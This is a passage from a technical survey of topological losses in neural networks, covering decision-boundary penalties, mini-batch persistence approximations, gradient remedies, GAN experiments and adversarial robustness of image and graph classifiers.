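A graph can miss islands or create false ones. Suppose that the training points 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line all have negative scores, but the classifier gives positive scores between 1.2 and 1.8. No vertex lies on this island, so the penalty misses it. A positive region may also have the shape of a horseshoe with no training points in its bend. The graph may then connect the two ends only through negative points, so the penalty counts one region as two. A fine grid avoids both errors but is possible only in very low dimensions. With 300 values per axis, a grid in ten dimensions would have about $6 \times 10^{24}$ vertices.

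Nigmetov and colleagues reduce the problem by adding up to 15 random points around each training point. These points don't need labels, since the method uses only the network's outputs. They make the graph denser near the data, but not specifically near the boundary.

In *Finding the Homology of Decision Boundaries with Active Learning*, Li, Dasarathy and colleagues (2020) aim to find the topology of the ideal boundary, where both classes are equally likely, using few labels. Their algorithm builds a graph of unlabelled points and repeatedly requests the label of the point halfway along the shortest path between two points of opposite classes. This works like a binary search for the boundary. The algorithm then builds a complex from nearby points of opposite classes and computes its persistent homology.

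The method provably recovers the boundary's topology if the sample is dense enough and the classes overlap only within a distance w of the boundary, where

$$w < (3 - 2\sqrt{2})\,\tau \approx 0.17\,\tau.$$

For a circular boundary, $\tau$ is the radius. In general, it is small if the boundary bends sharply anywhere or if two parts of it come close together. An island of radius 0.1 therefore limits the permitted overlap to about 0.017, so the small islands that a penalty should remove are the hardest to recover reliably. Li and colleagues use the topology to choose among models, not as a training penalty. One could examine a trained classifier by running the same search with its predictions as labels, which would require no human labelling.

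For ReLU networks, the topology of the decision boundary can also be computed exactly. Such a network divides the input space into polyhedra and is linear on each one. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* describes an algorithm by Masden that recovers the boundary's topology from these polyhedra. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of units but exponential in the number of input dimensions, so it is unsuitable for images.

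### Crooked boundaries in one piece

Even if a topological penalty detected every component of a decision boundary, it would not measure the boundary's shape. Across a unit square, a straight boundary has length 1, and a sawtooth whose edges slope at 45 degrees has length 1.41. Neither is penalised, because each is a single piece. Adding a circular island of radius 0.05 to the straight boundary brings the total length to only 1.31 but incurs a penalty, even though the sawtooth is longer and therefore more complicated by that measure.

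In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) measure the high-dimensional equivalent of this length. A thin layer around the boundary has a volume roughly proportional to the boundary's size, so they estimate how many random points lie in the layer. For each point, they take a small step in a direction that increases the classifier's loss and check whether the predicted class changes. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, convolutional networks with smaller boundaries were more accurate, but the relationship was less stable for fully connected networks. They measure the volume after training and don't add it to the loss.

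They also argue that persistent homology generally fails in high dimensions because distances between points become nearly equal. This only partly affects the penalty of Chen and colleagues, because their filtration is based on scores and uses distances only to determine which points are neighbours. But if the choice of neighbours is nearly arbitrary, the paths on which the program looks for saddles are nearly arbitrary too.

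*Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (2023) proposes counting the flat pieces that make up a ReLU network's decision boundary. The count distinguishes a sawtooth boundary from a straight one, but it doesn't reflect how the pieces are arranged and doesn't yet provide a differentiable penalty. The paper leaves open how best to measure and control the complexity of a boundary.

The topological penalty also doesn't depend on the distance from the boundary to the data. A boundary in one piece can pass very close to every training point without increasing the penalty, so a low penalty doesn't imply robustness to adversarial inputs.

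### Indirect effects on hidden layers

The penalty depends only on the network's output, although its gradient reaches the weights of every layer through backpropagation. If we double the weights and biases that lead into a hidden ReLU layer and halve the weights that lead out of it, the output and the penalty stay the same, but every merging distance in the layer's representation doubles. Many different hidden representations can give the same penalty, so a designer who wants a particular one needs a loss on the layer itself, such as the connectivity loss.

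## Computing cost, mini-batches and sparse gradients

A topological loss on a hidden layer requires computing persistent homology for a new set of representations at every training step. The amount of computation depends mainly on whether the loss uses only connected components or also loops.

To compute connected components, the program needs only the minimum spanning tree of the batch. Moor and colleagues give the worst-case running time for a batch of $m$ points as $O(m^2\,\alpha(m^2))$, where $\alpha$ grows so slowly that the time is practically proportional to the number of pairs of points. To compute loops, the program also needs triangles, and to compute voids, it needs tetrahedra.

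| Points in the batch | Edges | Triangles | Tetrahedra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 3,921,225 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 1,313,400 | 64,684,950 |

The standard algorithm takes time cubic in the number of simplices in the worst case. Doubling the batch from 100 to 200 points multiplies the number of triangles by about 8 and the worst-case time to find loops by about 500.

Real data rarely come close to the worst case. Wong and colleagues timed 100 gradient steps that moved random points in the plane towards a circle, using a loss that compares full diagrams of components and loops. The steps took 2.0 seconds with 128 points, 10.4 with 256, 107 with 512 and 656 with 1,024. Eight times as many points made the computation about 330 times slower, so the time grew as roughly the 2.8th power of the number of points. This is slower than the exponential growth they describe, but it still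 makes the computation too slow for large batches.

Moor and colleagues found that when the loss used only connected components, an epoch took less time as the batch size grew, presumably because it contained fewer training steps.

### When a batch can stand in for the dataset

The diagram of a batch can differ from that of the whole dataset. The Hausdorff distance $d_H$ limits the difference. For a batch drawn from a dataset, it is the distance from the worst-covered data point to the nearest point in the batch. The stability theorem implies that the bottleneck distance between the two diagrams is at most $2\,d_H$, so for a random batch $X^{(m)}$ from a dataset X,

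$$P\big(d_b(\mathrm{Dgm}(X), \mathrm{Dgm}(X^{(m)})) > \varepsilon\big) \le P\big(d_H(X, X^{(m)}) > \varepsilon/2\big).$$

Moor and colleagues state this result as the first theorem of their paper, but with $2\varepsilon$ on the right instead of $\varepsilon/2$. They correctly derive the factor of 2 between the two distances but make a mistake in the last step of the proof.

The published version is false for a dataset of three points, 0, 1 and 2, with batches of two. The full dataset has two merges, both at distance 1. The batch with 0 and 2 has a single merge at distance 2, so the bottleneck distance is 1. The Hausdorff distance is also 1. This batch is drawn one time in three, so the bottleneck distance exceeds 0.9 with probability 1/3. But the published bound would make this probability zero, because the Hausdorff distance never exceeds 1.8.

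The corrected constant is the best possible, because when the data points are 0, 1, 3 and 4 and the batch contains only 0 and 4, the Hausdorff distance is 1 and the bottleneck distance is 2.

The approximation works well when the batch covers the data evenly. For example, suppose the batch contains every fifth point from a ring of 100 evenly spaced points with radius 1. The loop is then born at 0.31 instead of 0.06 and dies at 1.78 instead of 1.75, so it keeps most of its persistence. Its birth shifts by 0.250, almost the full 0.251 that the bound allows, which is twice the Hausdorff distance.

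A random batch of 20 points covers the ring much less evenly. In just over half of such batches, the widest gap spans at least 16 of the original spacings, so the loop appears only at about 0.96 or later. This delay removes nearly half of the loop's persistence or more, even though every point lies exactly on the ring.

Outliers weaken the guarantee further. A batch of 100 drawn from 50,000 images has a 0.2 per cent chance of containing any particular image. If one image is at distance R from all the others, the Hausdorff distance between the batch and the full dataset is therefore at least R for 99.8 per cent of batches.

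High dimension has a similar effect on every point. Moor and colleagues estimate the expected Hausdorff distance from F(z), the share of pairwise distances that are at most z. For a dataset of n points, and treating the distances as independent, they obtain

$$\mathbb{E}[d_H] \le \int_0^\infty \Big(1 - \big[1 - (1 - F(z))^m\big]^{\,n-m}\Big)\, dz.$$

If no two points are closer than some distance D, then F is zero below D and the integral is at least D for any batch that leaves out a point. In the noisy ring in 10,000 dimensions, for example, all points are about 14 apart, so the theorem only guarantees that the diagrams differ by at most about 28, twice the largest merging distance.

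Batch size also limits the approximation. A batch of 100 has 99 merging distances, whereas a dataset of 50,000 has 49,999. A matching must therefore send at least 49,900 of the dataset's merging distances to the diagonal, each of which lies half its length away. The bottleneck distance is therefore at least half the dataset's 100th longest merging distance. The component diagrams can be close only if the dataset consists of at most 100 groups, with gaps inside each group that are small compared with the gaps that matter.

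These conditions seldom hold for a large image dataset. The average loss over batches is more accurately a separate objective that depends on the batch size. Stochastic gradient descent can minimise that objective whether or not it resembles the loss on the full dataset.

### Similar diagrams with different gradients

A batch's gradient may not be close to the full gradient, even when its diagram is close to the full diagram. Suppose 100 points form two clusters, each 0.01 wide and 5 apart. Almost any batch of 20 contains points from both clusters, so it has one merge near 5 and 18 at 0.01 or less. Its diagram is within about 0.02 of the full one.

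The closest pair of points across the gap determines the long merge. A batch contains both points of the full dataset's closest pair across the gap only about 4 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the gradient of this merge acts on a different pair. If the points can move independently, the batch gradient and the full-dataset gradient often move none of the same points.

The short merges matter more when the loss is the plain sum of persistences, because each of the 19 edges then contributes a gradient of the same size at its endpoints. The 18 short edges barely affect the bottleneck distance, but they supply 18 of the 19 gradient terms, in directions that depend on which points are in the batch. With squared persistences, the size of each term is proportional to the edge's length, so the long edge's term is at least 500 times as large as any short edge's.

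In a neural network, the choice of pair often matters less. The closest pairs in two batches lie in nearly the same places, and the loss pushes them in nearly the same direction. If the network treats similar inputs similarly, the gradients from both pairs change the shared weights in much the same way.

### Making sparse gradients denser

Every point in a batch belongs to at least one edge of the spanning tree, so a loss on all the components can move every point, while a loss on a single loop moves at most four. Carrière and colleagues tested ordinary topological descent on the Stanford bunny, a standard three-dimensional model with 35,947 points. With subsamples of 100 points, each step moved about four points, and the model showed no visible change after 200 epochs. At four points per step, 200 steps can move at most 800 points, or about 2 per cent of the model.

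Their survey describes four remedies.

**Stratified gradients** combine the gradients on both sides of a tie. The space of point clouds divides into regions, called strata, within which the order of the distances is fixed. The program computes the gradient $g_0$ in the current region and gradients $g_1, \dots, g_s$ in regions within a distance $\varepsilon$, and uses the shortest vector among their weighted averages:

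$$g = \arg\min \big\{ \|v\| : v \in \mathrm{Conv}(g_0, g_1, \dots, g_s) \big\}.$$

For the points A = (−5, 0), B = (5, 0) and C = (0, 12), ordinary gradient ascent on C's merging distance moves C alternately in the directions (5, 12)/13 and (−5, 12)/13. The shortest weighted average of the two gradients has the component (0, 12/13) at C, so C moves straight up, while A and B share the opposite movement.

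This method has a stronger guarantee than ordinary descent. It needs at most on the order of $1/(\eta \min(\varepsilon, \eta))$ steps to reach a cloud where some weighted average of gradients within distance $\varepsilon$ has length at most $\eta$. The theorem assumes that the clouds with a loss below any given level form a bounded set. A loss that depends only on distances violates this assumption, since the whole cloud can shift without changing the loss. Fixing the cloud's centre prevents the shift, but a loss that rewards larger loops still violates the assumption because the cloud can expand.

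**Big-step gradients** move all the edges that would otherwise take over the role of the selected edge. Suppose the points 0 and 1 form one cluster and 4 and 5 another, and the loss should raise their merging distance from 3 to 4.5. Ordinary descent moves only the points at 1 and 4. But the edges from 0 to 4 and from 1 to 5 have length 4, so either could join the clusters before the target is reached. The big-step method collects these edges in a set X and gives each of them the derivative of the selected edge e:

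$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \ell(e')} := \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \ell(e)} \qquad \text{for all } e' \in X,$$

where $\ell$ is an edge's length. Now all four points move. The inner two receive two pushes each and the outer two receive one.

The method applies to losses that move particular diagram points to particular targets. If several targets affect the same edge, the method heuristically keeps the target farthest from the edge's current length.

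**Averaged gradients** come from many small subsamples $S_1, \dots, S_n$:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} g(S_j).$$

Each subsample selects its own few points, so together the subsamples move many more points. For loops, about 510 subsamples of 50 points take the same total worst-case computation as one batch of 100, and they can run in parallel. A second version groups neighbouring vertices and computes persistence on the groups. Both versions change the objective, because a small sample has wider gaps than the full point cloud.

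**Interpolated gradients** extend the movement of the selected points to their neighbours. This is the technique that Carrière, Theveneau and Lacombe used to reshape a fixed latent space. If the selected points $x_i$ have gradients $a_i$, the field is

$$v(x) = \sum_{i \in I} \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) \alpha_i,$$

with the vectors $\alpha_i$ chosen so that $v(x_i) = a_i$. Finding them requires inverting a matrix with one row per selected point, which is cheap because there are so few. The program can compute the field on a subsample and then use it to move the whole cloud.

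For very small steps, an interpolated gradient lowers the loss by exactly as much as the ordinary one, because the extra points it moves don't affect the loss yet. It works better over longer steps, because when a selected point moves alone, one of its neighbours soon takes over its role in the diagram and the program has to start again with that neighbour.

Interpolation can move other points too far when two selected points are close together and have opposite gradients. Suppose the smoothing width is 0.3 and two selected points 0.03 apart each receive a push of size 1 away from the other. The smoothest field that matches these pushes is nearly linear around them, and a point 0.3 away on the same line moves about 12 times as far as the selected points. Short edges in a spanning tree produce such pairs, so the method suits a few large features better than many small ones.

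Carrière and colleagues timed four of the five methods on a cloud of about 100 points.

| Gradient | Time for 20 steps | Extra work per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.55 s | None |
| Interpolated | 0.64 s | Inverting a small matrix |
| Stratified | 4.55 s | Gradients in nearby regions and a minimisation |
| Big-step | 62.1 s | Finding the edges that must move together |

Each step of the big-step method took about 113 times as long as a step of ordinary descent, so in this setting it would need at least 113 times fewer steps to match ordinary descent's total running time. Interpolation added only about 16 per cent to the time per step.

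These remedies matter most when each point's coordinates are optimised directly, as in the bunny or a UMAP embedding. An encoder already spreads the effect of a sparse gradient to other points through its shared weights, although the neighbouring codes may not move in a helpful direction.

### Principal persistence measures

Instead of using small samples to approximate the full diagram, one can match the distribution of features across many small samples. Wong and colleagues do this with principal persistence measures, which Gómez and Mémoli introduced. For features of dimension q, each sample contains exactly 2q + 2 points, so two for components and four for loops. A sample of this size has at most one feature, and a short formula gives its birth and death:

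$$t_b = \max_{x} d(x, x^{(2)}), \qquad t_d = \min_{x} d(x, x^{(1)}),$$

where $x^{(1)}$ is the point farthest from x in the sample and $x^{(2)}$ is the second farthest. The feature exists only if $t_b < t_d$.

The quadrilateral with corners E = (3, 0), N = (0, 4), W = (−5, 0) and S = (0, −5) gives the following distances.

| Point | Farthest | Second farthest |
|---|---|---|
| E | 8 | 5.83 |
| N | 9 | 6.40 |
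| W | 8 | 7.07 |
| S | 9 | 7.07 |

The loop's birth is 7.07, the largest number in the last column, and its death is 8, the smallest in the middle column. The calculation uses no triangles and no matrix reduction, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of samples at once.

The principal persistence measure is the collection of all these birth-death pairs. For components, each sample is a pair of points that merge at their distance, so the measure is the distribution of pairwise distances and contains no information about the spanning tree. For loops, it describes how often four random points form a square-like arrangement, and at what sizes. A filled disc also contains many such arrangements, so a large number of them does not imply a hole.

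In return, the measure is less sensitive to outliers. A stray point at the centre of a ring of 100 points greatly shortens the loop's lifetime in the ordinary diagram. But only about 4 per cent of random samples of four points include the stray point, so it can change only a small part of the measure.

To compare the measures of two clouds, Wong and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy. This is zero when the two measures are the same, and it needs only a similarity between pairs of features. With birth b and persistence $\ell$, the similarity is

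$$k(z_1, z_2) = \ell_1 \ell_2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|z_1 - z_2\|^2}{2\sigma}\right), \qquad z = (b, \ell),$$

so features with little persistence count for little. The topological loss is a weighted sum of the discrepancies for components and loops.

Averaging over all possible samples also smooths the jumps in the gradient that a change of pairing can cause. Wong and colleagues prove that the gradient of their loss is continuous if the data have a smooth density, the networks have continuous derivatives and the measures are nontrivial. Training ReLU networks on a finite set of images meets neither of the first two conditions, so the theorem supports the method's stability only indirectly.

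In the timing test on circles, 100 steps with 2,048 samples took about 1 second for any cloud from 128 to 1,024 points. Computing full diagrams took 656 seconds for the largest cloud and 2 seconds for the smallest, so the time saved is modest at common batch sizes. The new method also had a hardware advantage, since it ran entirely on a graphics processor and the full computation did not.

Adding the loss made the full loop diagram of the moving points match the target's more closely, both for a circle and for two intersecting circles. The distance between the diagrams rose sharply at first, because the random cloud had to pass through arrangements with almost no loops before forming the right ones.

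### Image generation and scarce labels

Wong and colleagues tested the loss in generative adversarial networks. In these networks, a generator produces images and a discriminator maps real and generated images to latent vectors. The generator is trained to make the two sets of vectors similar, and the discriminator to keep them different. The main objective was the Cramér distance between the two distributions, and the new loss also compared their topology.

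The images were 32 by 32 pixels, from collections of anime faces and celebrity photographs (CelebA). Three measures compared 10,000 real and generated images using vectors from CLIP or DINOv2, another pretrained image model. Lower values are better.

| Measure | Anime faces, without | Anime faces, with | CelebA, without | CelebA, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean discrepancy, CLIP | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
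| Fréchet distance, DINOv2 | 954 | 781 | 723 | 701 |
| Wasserstein distance, CLIP | 0.629 | 0.608 | 0.680 | 0.667 |

All six values improve. The first measure falls by about a fifth on both datasets, but it also determined which training epoch to report. The other two measures improve by only 2 to 3 per cent on CelebA.

The results with few labels are much more striking. The researchers first trained the adversarial networks on all the images without labels, then froze the discriminator and trained a small classifier on its latent vectors, using 200 or 400 labelled images. The "labels only" network had the same discriminator and classifier architecture but did not use the unlabelled images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

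| Data and number of labels | Labels only | Cramér distance | With topological loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 200 | 67.2 | 62.7 | 76.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 400 | 71.0 | 68.6 | 80.6 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST, 200 | 48.4 | 47.8 | 75.8 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST, 400 | 55.1 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| MNIST, 200 | 80.5 | 71.1 | 96.6 |
| MNIST, 400 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 97.3 |

On Kuzushiji-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, adding the topological loss raises accuracy by 12 to 28 percentage points over the Cramér distance alone. The researchers report the best test accuracy from each run, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic, but the standard deviations are at most 2 points, and this choice can hardly explain such large gains.

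It is less certain that topology explains these accuracies. The part of the loss for connected components matches pairwise distances, and that alone might stop the discriminator from discarding information that a classifier needs. The accuracies are for the component and loop parts together, so we can't tell from them how much the loop part contributes. The Cramér baseline is weak, since it usually does worse than training without the unlabelled images.

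### Choosing the batch size, weight and scale

A batch has to be large enough to contain the feature the loss should control. For 100 random points on a circle of radius 1, the widest gap averages about 0.33, so the loop keeps roughly four fifths of its persistence. With 20 points, it often keeps half or less. For clusters, the number of points per cluster matters more than the total, which is one reason to build batches from sub-batches that each contain a single class.

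Moor and colleagues trained autoencoders with batch sizes from 16 to 128. Larger batches tended to give a lower reconstruction error but a higher topological loss, even after the loss was divided by the batch size, so topological losses from runs with different batch sizes are not directly comparable. They suggest that larger batches allow more complex arrangements of points. A given target distance also imposes a different constraint at each batch size, because the same distribution of codes produces longer merging distances in a smaller batch.

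Moor and colleagues searched for the weight $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 3 on a logarithmic scale. There is no reason to expect that range to suit other losses and data. If a loss consists of squared distances, doubling all the distances multiplies the loss by four, so the same $\lambda$ has four times the effect relative to an unchanged task loss. It is safer to choose $\lambda$ by a validation score that the topological loss doesn't optimise directly, such as accuracy on held-out labels.

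Dividing all distances by a typical distance in the batch removes this dependence on scale. The largest distance is a poor divisor because one outlier determines it. The median is more stable because a single point in a batch of 100 affects only 99 of the 4,950 distances. However, losses with an absolute target should keep their scale if a later step depends on it, as the neighbour count does in one-class learning.

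The program must also differentiate through the divisor. For points on a line, the persistences sum to the distance between the two end points. Dividing this sum by the largest distance therefore always gives 1, and the correct gradient is zero. But if the program treats the divisor as a constant, the gradient for the points 0, 1, 3 and 7 is (−1, 0, 0, 1)/7. Each descent step then moves the end points inwards, and the steps grow as the divisor shrinks, so the cloud contracts without any improvement in the loss.

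## Do topological losses make networks more robust?

Robustness can mean at least four things: a network may keep its accuracy when random noise corrupts its inputs, when an adversary makes small changes to them chosen to cause errors, when the data come from a new source, or when some of the training labels were wrong. A loss can help with one of these and not the others. On some datasets, densification achieved good accuracy from a few hundred labels, but this is a different property, because the test images are of the same kind as the training images.

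The main evidence on robustness to wrong labels comes from penalties on the decision boundary, and the 2018 penalty made little difference. Most of the other direct tests concern adversarial attacks. *Topo-ADV* (2026), which uses persistent homology to attack classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, describes research on topology and adversarial robustness as small but growing.

### What the stability theorem leaves open

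A common argument is that persistence diagrams change little under small perturbations, so a network trained with them should also resist small perturbations. Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues (2025), in *TopoReformer*, appeal to this stability when they propose a topological autoencoder as a filter against adversarial noise. But the theorem concerns movements of the representations, whereas an attacker moves the inputs. For a network f, inputs $x_i$ and perturbed inputs $x_i'$, it gives

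$$d_b\big(\mathrm{Dgm}(f(X)), \mathrm{Dgm}(f(X'))\big) \le 2 \max_i \|f(x_i) - f(x_i')\|.$$

The right-hand side depends on how far the network moves a representation when its input changes. Robustness requires this movement to be small, but the theorem does not limit it.

For example, suppose that the training inputs are 0, 1, 3 and 7 and the encoder is

$$f(x) = x + 10 \sin(2\pi x).$$

The sine is zero at every whole number, so the codes are also 0, 1, 3 and 7. The topological autoencoder's loss is zero, and so is the reconstruction error if the decoder returns each code unchanged. Suppose a classifier separates the codes 1 and 3 with a boundary at 2. Changing the input from 1 to 1.016 moves its code to about 2.02, on the wrong side of the boundary. That change is less than a hundredth of the distance between the two training inputs. No loss computed from the four codes can reflect this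 error, because the perturbed input isn't in the batch.

An unchanged diagram doesn't imply correct predictions either, since an attack could simply exchange the codes 1 and 3.

Two further conditions would close the gap. The first is a Lipschitz bound, a number L such that

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for all inputs, or at least for all those an attacker can reach. A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ then moves a representation by at most $L\varepsilon$. The second is a margin, which is the distance from the representation to the decision boundary. If the final layer is linear, with score $s_k(z) = w_k \cdot z + c_k$ for class k, an input with representation z keeps its predicted class k whenever

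$$L\varepsilon < \frac{s_k(z) - s_j(z)}{\|w_k - w_j\|}$$

for every other class j. Doubling all the representations doubles both L and the margin, so robustness depends on their ratio.

Distances between training examples give a lower bound on L but no upper bound. If two inputs are 0.1 apart and the connectivity loss pushes their codes to a distance of 2, L must be at least 20. A connectivity loss can therefore make a network more sensitive when a batch contains near-duplicates. Kumar and colleagues suggest that preserving topology implicitly limits the Lipschitz constant, but the encoder above is a counterexample, since it preserves the training topology perfectly and has a slope of about 64 at each training input.

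Densification could improve the margin if it made each class more compact without bringing the classes closer together, but its penalty doesn't ensure this. Its theory concerns the probability of natural inputs, and an attacker can choose an input that would almost never occur naturally.

Possible remedies include training on perturbed inputs and penalising sensitivity directly. *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks* (2020) penalised sensitivity without using persistent homology. It reported state-of-the-art verified robustness at the time on CIFAR-10, for changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value. Verification proves that no change within this limit alters the prediction, so a stronger attack cannot overturn the result. *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) aims to provide such guarantees for topological representations.

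### A topological autoencoder as a filter

Kumar and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and passed each image through a topological autoencoder first. A variational autoencoder, called the "reformer", then adjusted the result to suit the classifier. They trained both autoencoders on clean images only. The full system also has an auxiliary module that feeds the topological latent code into the reformer.

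They attacked classifiers of MNIST digits and of handwritten letters (EMNIST). Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, while keeping the total change within a limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error with a chosen confidence. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, in per cent for the stronger setting of each attack.

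| Attack | Data | No defence | Topological autoencoder alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | MNIST | 4.3 | 48.5 | 75.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | EMNIST | 33.9 | 27.7 | 68.8 |
| PGD, limit 0.01 | MNIST | 96.6 | 96.7 | 97.6 |
| PGD, limit 0.01 | EMNIST | 72.7 | 86.8 | 83.8 |

The PGD attack on MNIST was too weak to be informative, since the undefended classifier still scored 96.6. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the topological autoencoder greatly improved results on digits but worsened them on letters. Much of the full system's gain came from the reformer, which was trained using the class labels and the classifier's predictions.

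These attacks didn't account for the filter, so Kumar and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, which target the classifier and its defence together. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) replaces any part of the defence that blocks gradients with a differentiable substitute. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages gradients over random choices in the defence. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

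| Attack | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, defended | EMNIST, undefended | EMNIST, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOT | 99.1 | 9.2 | 97.7 | 28.3 |
| EOT and BPDA | 99.7 | 36.6 | 98.7 | 44.3 |
| BPDA | 99.6 | 81.1 | 95.3 | 84.5 |

Kumar and colleagues take the results under EOT as evidence that the defence does more than hide gradients. But an attacker can choose the best attack, and BPDA alone succeeds more than four times in five. Adding EOT to BPDA more than halves the success rate on MNIST, which is odd because better gradient estimates should help the attacker. The combined attack may have been poorly optimised.

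A third test used watermarks that make text-recognition software read a word as one the attacker has chosen. The filter, used here without the reformer, reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100 per cent to between 44 and 88 per cent on five recognition models. By this measure, an attack fails if the software reads anything other than the attacker's target, even if that reading is also wrong. Character accuracy, which is more informative, rose on all five models, in one case from 48 to 71 per cent.

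None of these experiments isolates the effect of the topological loss. An ordinary autoencoder also removes detail that it can't reconstruct, and Kumar and colleagues didn't test the same autoencoder with the topological weight set to zero. They also don't report how much the results varied between training runs.

### Graph networks under attack

*When Witnesses Defend* (Arafat, Basu and colleagues, 2024) adds a topological layer and loss to graph neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph. In the Cora-ML dataset, for example, the nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations. Most of the attacks it tests against poison the training data by adding or deleting edges.

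The layer computes persistence images of the graph around selected landmark nodes and of the whole graph, and combines them with the network's representations. To save time, it builds complexes only on the landmarks and uses the other nodes to determine which landmarks to connect. In Cora-ML, the landmarks are 5 per cent of the nodes. The loss belongs to the family that Brüel-Gabrielsson and colleagues introduced, and is applied to components.

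Minimising this loss pushes the most persistent components towards zero most strongly, although Arafat and colleagues argue that it removes brief features and keeps persistent ones. This happens because their sum includes every feature, and a component born at 0 that merges at distance d contributes an amount proportional to $d^{p+q}$, with the larger of p and q set to 2.

They also bound how far an attack can move the final representation. The bound contains the Lipschitz constant of the graph network, so it doesn't avoid the gap described above. The representation is a product of two encodings, and the proof wrongly bounds the change in this product by the product of the changes in the two encodings. If only one encoding changes, that bound is zero, but the representation can still change.

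The experiments are more informative. In the main ones, Arafat and colleagues computed the topological features from the clean graph, assuming this was possible before the attack. They then repeated some tests with features from the poisoned graph. The table gives accuracy on Cora-ML in per cent, averaged over ten runs. The attack, mettack, changed 10 per cent of the edges. Pro-GNN and GNNGuard are existing defences, and the other three are ordinary graph networks.

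| Network | Without the layer | Features from the clean graph | Features from the poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 70.4 | 73.4 | 71.3 |
| GAT | 72.6 | 75.8 | 73.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 70.9 | 81.2 | 73.6 |
| Pro-GNN | 71.6 | 72.5 | 72.7 |
| GCN with GNNGuard | 69.1 | 80.0 | 70.2 |

The average gain is 5.6 points with features from the clean graph, but the defence then has information that the attacker couldn't alter. With features from the poisoned graph, the gain falls to 1.4 points. The same layer raises accuracy by an average of 1.6 points when there is no attack, so on this dataset it seems to make the networks slightly more accurate without reducing the damage from the attack. The result for GCN is better on Polblogs, a network of political blogs, where the layer adds 1.6 points without an attack and 5.4 points under attack, even with poisoned features.

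Some of these gains are also close to the variation between runs. For GCN on Cora-ML, the gain with poisoned features is 0.92 points, and the reported standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.49 for the difference.

It is also unclear how much the loss contributes. Under the same attack, adding only the local features raised GCN's accuracy from 70.4 to 71.3 per cent, and adding only the global features raised it to 70.7. Adding both sets of features and the loss raised it to 73.4. No test used both sets without the loss, so the effect of the loss can't be separated from the effect of combining the features. Arafat and colleagues themselves write that it was unknown whether topological loses improve adversarial robustness.

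In one experiment, Arafat and colleagues ran an adaptive attack that changed 20 per cent of the edges. When the attacker changed the graph after training, GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML was 60.3 per cent with the layer and 60.1 without it. When the attacker changed the graph before training, the layer raised accuracy from 60.5 to 63.5 per cent. The attacker didn't differentiate through the topological features, because Arafat and colleagues considered this impossible. But attacks on graphs already use continuous approximations to discrete edge changes, and persistent homology has usable gradients, so a stronger attack may exist. *Topologically-Stabilized Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports further experiments on robustness in graph networks.

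### Preserving neighbours during adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a network to classify attacked inputs correctly, but it usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Mi, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Topology-preserving Adversarial Training for Alleviating Natural Accuracy Degradation*, attribute part of this drop to changes in which images are neighbours in the representation space. They call these neighbour relations topology and don't compute persistent homology.

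Their method trains an ordinary network alongside the adversarially trained one. In each network, it turns the similarities between representations into probabilities that one image is a neighbour of another:

$$p_{i|j} = \frac{2 - \tilde d_{ij}}{\sum_{k \ne j} (2 - \tilde d_{jk})}.$$

Here $\tilde d_{ij}$ is the cosine distance between images i and j, minus the distance from j to its nearest neighbour. A loss then pulls the second network's probabilities towards those of the first. In the published algorithm, the first network receives clean images and the second receives attacked ones. The loss therefore uses attacked images, unlike a topological loss computed on clean batches.

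Mi and colleagues added this loss to TRADES, a standard adversarial training method. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several attacks.

| Training | Clean images | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 85.72 | 56.10 | 53.87 | 53.40 |
| TRADES with neighbour loss | 87.07 | 58.51 | 56.81 | 54.70 |

The improvement under AutoAttack, a stronger test, is about half of that under PGD. Adding the loss to another method, ECAS, raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.12 points. The table of results doesn't report variation between runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

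The clearest benefit is on clean images. On CIFAR-100, adding the neighbour loss to adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 56.5 to 65.3 per cent and accuracy under PGD from 30.9 to 34.0 per cent. The loss trained the network to copy the neighbour relations of an ordinary network, which reached 77.4 per cent on clean images but 0 under PGD. Good neighbour relations on clean images are evidently not enough for robustness. Most of the robustness comes from adversarial training, and the neighbour loss reduces the drop in clean accuracy that this training causes.

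### New kinds of data

Researchers use topological losses in vision-language models mainly to adapt the models to new tasks or data. Zhang et al. (2024), in *Homology Consistency Constrained Efficient Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, tested their component-based alignment of images and texts on 11 datasets with few labelled images, and on domain generalisation, where the test data differ in kind from the training data. They conclude that the method is robust, here meaning robust to a shift in the data rather than to an attack.

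Huang suggests that aligning images and texts with RTD could make models more robust, but the experiments measure only ordinary accuracy after training on 1 to 16 images per class. *Topological Alignment of Shared Vision-Language Embedding Space* (You, Kang and Jung, 2026) uses persistent homology to align multilingual versions of CLIP, whose representations favour English. Better results in other languages would be a useful kind of robustness to distribution shift, but wouldn't imply robustness to noisy images.

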